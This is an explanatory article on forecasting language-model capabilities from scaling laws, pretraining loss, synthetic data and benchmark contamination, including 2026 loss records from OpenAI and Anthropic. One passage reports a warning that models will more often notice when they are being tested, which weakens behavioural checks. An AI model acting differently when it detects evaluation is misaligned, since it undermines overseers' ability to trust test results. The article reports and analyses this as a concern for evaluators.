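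The advantage of machine text was smaller when projecting to larger models than when projecting to more text, and models trained only on rewritten pages fell behind those trained on web pages as model size increased. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's for questions and answers, and worse for encyclopedic prose.

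How far machine text extends the supply of training text depends on whether one counts tokens or their usefulness for training. If 30% of every training set is machine-written, the stock of human text supports 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many tokens, enough for five more months of growth at 2.4-fold a year. If the mixture really makes text five to ten times as useful, the supply lasts about two to two and a half years longer.

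### When scores move more than the loss

Kang and colleagues measured only loss, so the shares in the table may not be the best ones for downstream tasks. Evidence from human text suggests that average loss does not always track downstream performance. Training Llama models on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 left their average validation loss unchanged but greatly lowered their loss on MMLU. A generated textbook, with its explanations, worked examples and exercises, is even more like an exam than FineWeb-Edu's educational pages are, and it has very little in common with the web pages and forum posts that make up most validation text.

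According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argue that textbook-style text helps most with reasoning in large training runs, where more web text adds little. They also acknowledge that it may weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent things. A model trained this way could look mediocre on a general validation corpus and still do very well on a reasoning test.

A curve from loss to score fitted on web-trained models would then predict too low a score. If textbook text lowered the loss on ARC-Challenge questions by 0.05 without changing the loss on web pages, accuracy would rise by five or six percentage points according to the sigmoid that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, but a forecast from the validation loss wouldn't change. The forecast could also be too high, because rewritten pages that lower the loss on many kinds of prose may not improve mathematics.

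Forecasting task results from validation loss may be safer when the training text has only been paraphrased, since paraphrasing didn't change the relationship between the two in experiments by Qin and colleagues. Generating textbooks or using question-and-answer formats also changes what the model is trained to do.

A developer can correct the forecast by training the small models on the same mixture as the large one and predicting the downstream loss instead of the general loss. This works only if the share of machine-written text is the same at every size. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the best share changed with model size, so a developer who always uses the best share changes the mixture as the models grow, and the small runs are no longer an exact guide to the large one. Forecasters outside the company have a harder problem, because developers rarely publish how much of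 their training text is machine-written.

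## Forecasting from public models whose training data is unknown

The forecasts described so far come from researchers who can choose the text their models are trained on. Outsiders can't train a series of small models on a leading company's mixture of text, because the company doesn't publish it. They have only public models, their benchmark scores, and rough estimates of the compute used to train each one. From these they fit observational scaling laws, which describe how scores change with compute across existing models instead of models trained for the purpose. The main risk is that the models differ in training text as well as compute, and outsiders usually have a figure only for the compute.

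### Scores against compute

The simplest method is to plot the scores of public models against their estimated compute and fit a curve. David Owen did this in a 2024 study, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that Owen pooled models from different developers even though some developers get more from each unit of compute than others. The curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

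ln(Q / (1 − Q)) = a + b · log₁₀C

Q is the score as a fraction, C is compute, and a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the left-hand side. If models score 20% at 10²³ operations and 50% at 10²⁴, the left-hand side rises from −1.39 to 0, so b is 1.39. The formula then predicts 80% at 10²⁵ and 94% at 10²⁶.

The compute figures are themselves estimates. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Epoch AI got 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations from the 6ND formula and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from multiplying the published GPU-hours by each chip's speed and an assumed 43% utilisation. It settled on a middle value of 7.9 × 10²⁴. Its figure for Mistral Large rests on a news report that training cost under 20 million euros and a guess at the hourly price of a chip. For GPT-4, the 90% interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Random errors in these estimates flatten a fitted curve, which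 tends to make compute look less useful than it is.

Epoch AI used these estimates to relate compute to scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Below 10²⁴ operations, most models did little better than chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, the gain was about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

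Individual models can be far from the trend. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% on GPQA Diamond after training with about 10²⁴ operations, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with about 21 times as much compute. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4 would be expected to score 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but it scored 9 points lower. DeepSeek-V2 came out almost a year later, and Epoch AI attributes the general advantage of newer models at equal compute to better methods.

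### When the benchmark is nearly solved

The 12-point figure describes models from 2023 and 2024 trained with up to a few times 10²⁵ operations, and it can't be extended much further. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 51% at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a straight line from there reaches 100% at about 5 × 10²⁹. The best models have since come close to 100% with far less compute, so most of the later progress must have come from something other than pretraining compute. Epoch AI's trend leaves out OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, because its compute is unknown.

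A sigmoid cannot predict scores above 100%, but its slope near the top is small. Suppose that accuracy runs from 25% to 100% and rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest. The slope is then 5.5 points per tenfold increase at an accuracy of 90%, and 3 points at 95%. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone moves a score of 95% by about 1.5 points, so two models that differ tenfold in compute would be hard to tell apart. Epoch AI's relation is still a useful record of how much scores improved with compute in that period, but it has very little value as a forecast for today's models.

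### A few capabilities behind many scores

Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a measure of what each model can already do. Their method has three steps.

Ruan and colleagues first reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. A family is a set of models, such as Llama 2, that one developer trained at several sizes with a similar recipe. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the eight scores overlap heavily. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three sums accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second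 emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Ruan and colleagues treat these three numbers as the model's capabilities, S.

In the second step, they related capabilities to compute within each family:

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to family f. Each has three components, one for each component of S, so a family can gain a lot of programming ability but little general knowledge from each tenfold increase in compute. For the first component, the straight line explained over 90% of the variation within each family.

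The third step relates capabilities to the score Q on some new task:

ln(Q / (1 − Q)) ≈ β · S + α

Here β and α depend on the task but not on the model family, so a forecaster can fit them to all the public models at once, including closed models such as GPT-4 whose compute has not been disclosed.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² operations) and forecast the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. The forecasts were much more accurate than those from compute alone, even when the fit used only models that scored poorly. Scores that had seemed to jump suddenly when plotted for a handful of models followed steep but smooth curves when plotted for all 77. The researchers published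 their fitted formulas in May 2024, and four months later the forecasts were still accurate for 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

They also used models that scored at least 10 points lower to predict GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks, which require a model to take many actions in a row. That test is weaker because the held-out group contained only GPT-4 on one set and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the other.

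The third step predicts the stronger model's score on a downstream task from its scores on the standard benchmarks, so it works only once that model has been run on them. A forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet also needs the second step, which depends on constants specific to the model's family.

### Why each family needs its own slope

An invented example shows what the family constants do. Suppose there are two capabilities, general knowledge and programming, and two model families that score 0 on both at 10²² operations. Each tenfold increase in compute raises knowledge by 1.0 and programming by 0.2 in a family trained on general text, and raises knowledge by 0.6 and programming by 0.8 in a family trained largely on code. For some agent task, the left-hand side of the score formula is −2 + 0.5 × knowledge + programming.

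| Compute (FLOP) | Score, general-text family | Score, code family |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 12% | 12% |
| 10²³ | 21% | 29% |
| 10²⁴ | 35% | 55% |
| 10²⁵ | 52% | 79% |

The slope on this task is 0.7 per tenfold increase for the general-text family and 1.1 for the code family. A single curve fitted to both would have a slope of about 0.9, which is wrong for both.

Ruan and colleagues convert such differences into compute by asking how many operations a reference family, in their case Llama 2, would have needed to match a given model. In the example, the code model was trained with 10²⁴ operations. To match it on the agent task, the general-text family would need 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 14 times as many. To match it on general knowledge, the general-text family would need only 1.6 × 10²³, about a sixth as many. A family's efficiency therefore depends on the task.

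In the real data, the outliers were model families with unusual training text. Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on machine-written textbooks, were far more capable for their compute than the rest, although the estimate leaves out the compute used to generate the textbooks. Phi and the code-trained DeepSeek-Coder also began to benefit from chain-of-thought reasoning at smaller scales than other families, but gained less from it as they grew. Ruan and colleagues think this suggests that pretraining data shapes how models scale.

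Model families also differ in design and in tokens per parameter, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of a slope is due to data. In controlled experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changing the training text moved the loss curves about ten times as far as any other change, so data is the most likely cause. The method also assumes that every model in a family uses compute equally well, and it doesn't account for test questions that leaked into the training data.

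### What a given amount of compute can reach

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the scores that the best models, rather than the average model, reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and over 2,000 new ones of models from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a sigmoid in log compute to the 98th percentile of scores, so that 98% of models should fall below the curve. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. The researchers chose not to fit the maximum because it can rise just because more people build on a popular model, and because a single lucky or contaminated model can set it.

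The curves were fitted to models from one period and checked on models from the next, over four periods ending in March 2025, to test whether they still held for newer models.

| Benchmark | 98th-percentile score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Curve fitted to one period, checked on the next |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83% | Somewhat too low at first |
| BBH | 70% | Held |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56% | Held |
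| MATH Level 5 | 54% | Too low, as the boundary kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 54% | Held |
| GPQA | 42% | Held |

"Held" means that the share of new models below the curve was within two points of 98%. This test is one-sided, since a curve drawn far too high would have 100% of models below it and still pass. The result therefore shows that newer models seldom beat the old curves, but it is weaker evidence about whether the curves were too generous. Compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. The average miss was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 points for a single fixed score that ignored compute.

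The researchers checked the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already covered, so the curves don't show what a model with ten times more compute than any before it would score. On benchmarks where the curve held, a developer with a fixed budget can use it to estimate roughly how well the next generation of models can do.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th percentile of scores on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Pretrained models were already close to this boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. The mathematics gains therefore seem to have come largely from post-training, while larger models still score higher on knowledge tests.

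The researchers also repeated the component analysis of Ruan and colleagues on their own models. Three components again accounted for about 95% of the variation, but when they pooled all the families, only the first clearly rose with compute. The gains from compute that hold across training recipes may therefore be mostly in general ability, while a model's particular strengths may depend on its family.

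### Forecasts from the early part of a run

If a developer publishes checkpoints, an outsider can forecast a model's later accuracy from its early results, without assuming anything about its training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network to do this, using 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 public DataDecide runs that cover six model sizes and 24 corpora. For a new run, the network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 tokens of validation text, and predicts the accuracies for the other 80%.

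A logistic curve had nearly twice the network's average error, although it used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. It did especially badly when the data changed. On Pythia and on a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a pure transformer, its error was around four times as high as on a repeat of a familiar run with a new random seed. About 90% of the network's advantage came from using past accuracies as input, and about 10% from the separate token probabilities. Adding only the average loss did not help. An early accuracy curve evidently reflects the effect of a corpus on accuracy better than the average loss does, even though the network has no input identifying the corpus.

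The network's average error was only about two points, partly because the scores don't vary much. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curve and 2.0 for the network. The network's 80% prediction ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. Given the first fifth of two runs, its forecasts identified the better final model in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. All the tasks were classification, and the models in the training runs had at most 1 billion parameters.

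Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a measurement that tracks ability more closely than average loss in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They feed a model an expert's written solution to a problem and compare the model's predictions with the expert's text at each token. They record, for example, whether the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model is. Averaging ten such measures over the tokens, with eight different weightings, gives 80 proxy metrics. A model too weak to complete a solution may still predict some of the expert's tokens, so the metrics can distinguish between models that all score zero.

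Their first test ranked 18 public reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web pages had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, as expected for models trained on different text. A weighted combination of the proxy metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights, while the best single metric reached 0.54.

In a second test, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from about the first eighteenth of pretraining to forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at the end of pretraining. Over ten benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points when they forecast from a proxy metric, 5.9 from the loss on web pages, and 5.5 from a sigmoid in log training steps, the kind of curve Owen used. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and its advantage came from avoiding large misses. Patel and colleagues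 point out that these results come from one model, and that no single metric was best in every setting.

The same metrics put over 85% of pairs of DataDecide's 25 corpora in the right order, using models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ordinary benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy.

Proxy metrics require the probability that a model gives to each token, which outsiders can compute for open models but seldom for closed ones. The expert solutions in these tests came from other language models. A model trained on the output of those models might predict their wording well without being equally good at solving the problems, so unknown training data could distort proxy metrics too.

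### Test questions in the training data

Training data distorts a forecast most directly when it contains the test questions. Developers can check for this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training models to work at a computer's command line, compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It checks for identical passages, near-duplicates, and differently worded tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders can't do this without the training text, so they have to look for suspicious patterns in the scores.

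*Prescriptive Scaling* mentions a public model called Benchmaxx, built on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, that scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause of the gap, but a real improvement in method would normally raise the scores of several models.

They also looked for subtler leaks by comparing scores on two mathematics tests: AIME 2025, a school competition from February 2025, and MATH-500, an older set of problems. If the AIME questions had leaked into training data, models released after the competition should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would suggest. Among 90 models, the later ones did do slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The comparison can't rule out a modest leak of AIME questions, and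 it can't detect leaks of MATH-500, which came out before all 90 models.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also train a model for a type of test without showing it the questions. They may add question-and-answer data to the pretraining text, rewrite documents to look like exam questions, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

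They tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. They fitted

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c is the log compute at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 worked mathematics problems) and fitted the formula again.

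| Test | Advantage of newer models, in points | After the same fine-tuning for all |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, options listed | 12.0 | About 1 |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | About 1 |

ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer text it assigns the highest probability, and in that format the newer models had no significant advantage. The advantage appeared only when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. When they scored MMLU by the probability of the answer text, the newer models' advantage disappeared too. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at the multiple-choice format.

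The evidence for mathematics is less clear. Some 200 million tokens of worked problems could teach an older model to solve problems it could not solve before, so the newer models' skill may be real even though fine-tuning can reproduce it. Either way, their advantage came from the text they were trained on, not from more compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best scores against compute, with one curve for older models and one for all models, and measured progress since November 2023 as the area between the curves. Giving all models the same fine-tuning shrank this area about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K.

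Fine-tuning on the test task also made the older models' MMLU scores follow compute more closely. Before fine-tuning, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in scores. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, it explained 95%, and the compute at which scores began to rise fell from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations. A smooth trend across public models may therefore partly reflect how much test practice their training data contained. This could make recent benchmarks look easier to forecast than abilities that nobody has trained for.

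### A change of data mistaken for a return to compute

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score if the training data stays the same. Three older models were trained on general text. Three newer, larger models were trained on a mixture with more exam-like text, which adds 7 points at any model size, about as much as the MMLU effect above. A forecaster sees only each model's compute and score.

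| Compute (FLOP) | Training text | Score with a sudden change of text | Score if the text changes gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²² | General | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3.2 × 10²² | General | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| 1.0 × 10²³ | General | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| 3.2 × 10²³ | More exam-like | 52.0 | 49.2 |
| 1.0 × 10²⁴ | More exam-like | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ | More exam-like | 62.0 | 62.0 |

A straight line fitted to the scores in the third column has a slope of 13.6 points per tenfold increase in operations and explains 98% of the variation, but over a quarter of the slope comes from the change of text. The line predicts a score of 83% at 10²⁶ operations, while a model trained on the newer mixture would score 77%. The line also predicts that a score of 80% takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but that model would need 2 × 10²⁶.

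The fourth column gives the scores if developers add exam-like text gradually, so that the text column no longer describes two separate groups. These scores lie exactly on a line with a slope of 12.8, so a forecaster would see no jump, but the forecast would still be wrong for the same reason.

In the sudden-change case, adding a term like θ · N would recover the true slope of 10 if the forecaster knew which mixture each model had used. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the release date as a substitute for the mixture. When the change is gradual, a date cutoff removes only part of the error. If compute and text change in perfect step, no formula can separate their effects, and the forecaster needs models that break the pattern, such as small models trained on recent text.

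Epoch AI lists three of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with about 72 billion parameters, released in February, June and September 2024. Their training sets grew from 3 trillion to 7 trillion and then 18 trillion tokens, and their estimated training compute grew from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁴ and then 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Their MATH Level 5 scores were 19%, 43% and 58%. If compute alone explained the gain, scores would rise 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, about three times the trend across all models, and a model trained with seven times more compute than the September one would score 100%. Much of the gain probably came from changes in the training text and in post-training between releases, but the published scores don't show how much.

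## What a leading lab's loss record can forecast

Forecasters outside the leading companies usually have a model's scores and a rough estimate of its compute, but not the pretraining loss that connects the two. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of some of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text, and named the abilities that had appeared at several levels of loss. He also predicted new abilities at a lower loss.

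### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the models on text from its internal codebase that it had held out of their training data. It reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. The table also lists the perplexity, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
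| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A model that OpenAI doesn't name | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative" abilities, as yet unknown |

OpenAI's researchers had tested their models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. They began to get important results one after another when they switched to the model at 0.76.

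In the expected loss window of 0.68 to 0.70, a model would predict the code about as well as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear in that window and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. The post also warns that current methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well by then, partly because models will more often notice when someone is testing them.

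The record leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the text they trained on makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability, as OpenAI acknowledges. Pachocki chose code anyway because OpenAI's researchers rely most on the loss on code when they judge progress in pretraining. The post lists four limits of loss as a shared measure: companies train and test on different text, the loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

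Microsoft then measured the loss of its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. It was 0.819, which Microsoft described as close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models use the same tokenizer, so their losses are directly comparable, which is rare for models from different companies.

### From a fall in loss to effective compute

A forecaster can measure the small difference between losses of 0.82 and 0.76 in effective compute, which is the compute an older method would have needed to reach the same loss. It equals the compute used multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, so a developer who uses four times as many operations and a recipe that is twice as efficient raises effective compute eightfold.

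For compute-optimal models, the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks as compute to the power −s. If the loss falls from L₁ to L₂, effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of

C₂/C₁ = [(L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E)]^(1/s)

If the compute exponent s is 0.15, a little below the 0.178 of the corrected Chinchilla law, and the loss floor is 0.6, then a fall in loss from 0.82 to 0.76 shrinks the gap above the floor from 0.22 to 0.16, a ratio of 1.375. Raising this ratio to the power 1/0.15 gives an 8.4-fold increase in effective compute. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall shrinks the gap from 0.52 to 0.46, and the increase is 2.3-fold.

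| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.82 to 0.76 | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.3 | 2.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 8.1 times |
| 0.6 | 8.4 times | 46 times |
| 0.65 | 18 times | about 850 times |

The floor affects the answer far more than the exponent does. With an exponent of 0.178, the 8.4 becomes 6.0 and the 2.3 becomes 2.0. OpenAI expects models to reach a loss of 0.68, which implies a floor below that, but the published losses don't narrow the floor down much further. A floor from another study won't help either, because the texts and tokenizers differ. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.85 for models trained on StarCoder, a corpus of code, and OpenAI's models are already below that on their own test text.

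Effective compute can rise even if a developer doesn't use more computers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). That limit is less than three times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so better methods and data must account for much of the progress since.

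How fast methods improve is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions would change some of these estimates by close to a factor of ten. The estimates also define effective compute by holding capability fixed instead of loss, and the two definitions can give different results when a method improves capability but not loss, or the reverse.

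### The break in early 2026

For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of roughly four to ten.

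Scaling laws suggest that the loss should fall more slowly over time, because steady growth in effective compute lowers it by less each year. The loss can fall faster only if effective compute grows faster. With an exponent of 0.15 and a loss floor of 0.6, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.878, one year's progress at the old rate, takes 1.7 times the effective compute. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.772, half a year's progress at the new rate, takes 12 times. With a floor of 0.3, the factors are 1.3 and 2.8.

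The old rate averages over an uneven record. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had reached 0.876 in between, but sustained improvement began only with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. OpenAI's methods may still have improved during the flat period, because a developer can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model.

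OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If AI speeds up pretraining research, the loss could fall faster than extrapolation from past compute would suggest. Pachocki thinks a wave of such advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artifact. That is possible, because OpenAI concedes that the held-out set is small. But chance alone probably can't explain the bend, because every model was tested on the same text. Unusually difficult code in that text would raise every model's loss, which would shift the whole curve without bending it much.

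A more specific worry is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o introduced another, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 5%, and the tokenizer change would account for part of the flatness in the curve. It could not explain the fall in loss since February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

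Changes in the training text could explain more of it. Developers presumably trained on more and better code as coding became one of the main uses of their models. A model trained on more code predicts code better at the same compute, even if it is no better at anything else. Under the formula with an exponent of 0.15, a new mixture that cuts the gap above the floor by a tenth is equivalent to a doubling of effective compute.

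Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much the choice of text contributes. They took a published training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of recipe and corpus. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, improvements in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and improvements in recipes the same effect as using 3.7 times. If the two multiply, the total is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate of several-fold a year, but the models were tiny and the comparison left out post-training.

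If data also drove most of the progress at OpenAI, the fall in its loss could come partly from code-heavy text and partly from general improvement, and we can't tell from a single loss on code how much each contributed.

Anthropic's loss record offers some support for a real acceleration. On December 4, Anthropic published the loss curve of its Claude models. Techkoll reports that, according to METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights, because Anthropic measured loss on its own data.

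The forecast depends heavily on which slope continues. Starting from a model at 0.76, the lab would reach 0.69 in a little over five months at the new rate, but would need more than three years at the old rate.

### Abilities matched to losses afterwards

OpenAI emphasises that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. The table of levels matches abilities to losses after the fact, which is much easier than predicting them. Each level is also based on a single model, whereas Du and colleagues confirmed their MMLU threshold with models of several sizes.

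As the loss fell, post-training and other things also improved, and models used more computation to answer each question. Any of these changes could have produced the mathematical results or contributed to them. The jump in mathematics came with a change of model, so it coincided with everything else that was new in that model.

Even if the loss were the cause of the new ability, the record would show only roughly where the threshold is. Suppose the previous model had a loss of 0.80 and solved no open problems. The ability could then have appeared at any loss between 0.80 and 0.76. That range covers a 4.4-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.6, and a 1.7-fold increase if it is 0.3.

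The forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is more useful than the levels identified in retrospect because OpenAI made it beforehand. But it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result at that level would seem to confirm it. It would be clearly wrong only if models passed through that range and nothing new appeared. A more testable forecast would specify a task, a success rate and a loss, and fix in advance how much post-training the model receives.

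### Models with the same loss and different abilities

OpenAI's models show why a forecast has to include post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the index.

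| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss changed by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

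GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss that was 0.028 lower. At that rate, matching o3's score by pretraining alone would have required a loss of about 0.84. Reducing the loss from 0.904 to 0.84 takes roughly five times the effective compute if the loss floor is 0.6, and about twice if it is 0.3. These estimates are rough because they rely on one comparison between two models that also differed in their post-training.

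The gains continued after o3. In Epoch AI's published index values, o3 scores 147.1 rather than 149, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December 2025, a gain of 8 points in eight months. GPT-5.2 Pro's base model had a loss close to GPT-4's.

Kaplan concludes that the loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If so, a forecaster who knows only that a future model will have a loss of 0.69 could predict the least it will be able to do, but not what it might be able to do after more post-training.

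### The faster trend of reasoning models

The scores of the best models began to rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

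These measures may not be independent evidence. Researchers choose benchmarks partly by what current models can nearly do, which could distort both measures in the same way. The measures also use different kinds of scales, and ten points on the index may not mean the same thing at 130 as at 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures, three of which sped up. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more computation per answer within a few months of each other, so the timing alone doesn't show which change mattered most.

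The trend is clearer when each company is considered separately. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speedup that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Some observers attribute the later speedup to coding agents that help develop new models. nostalgebraist points out that each company sped up only once, and that the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice, to four times its original rate. One would expect this pattern if both companies moved to large-scale reinforcement learning at different times.

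The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. Coding agents could speed up progress again as they improve, but a company can adopt large-scale reinforcement learning only once.

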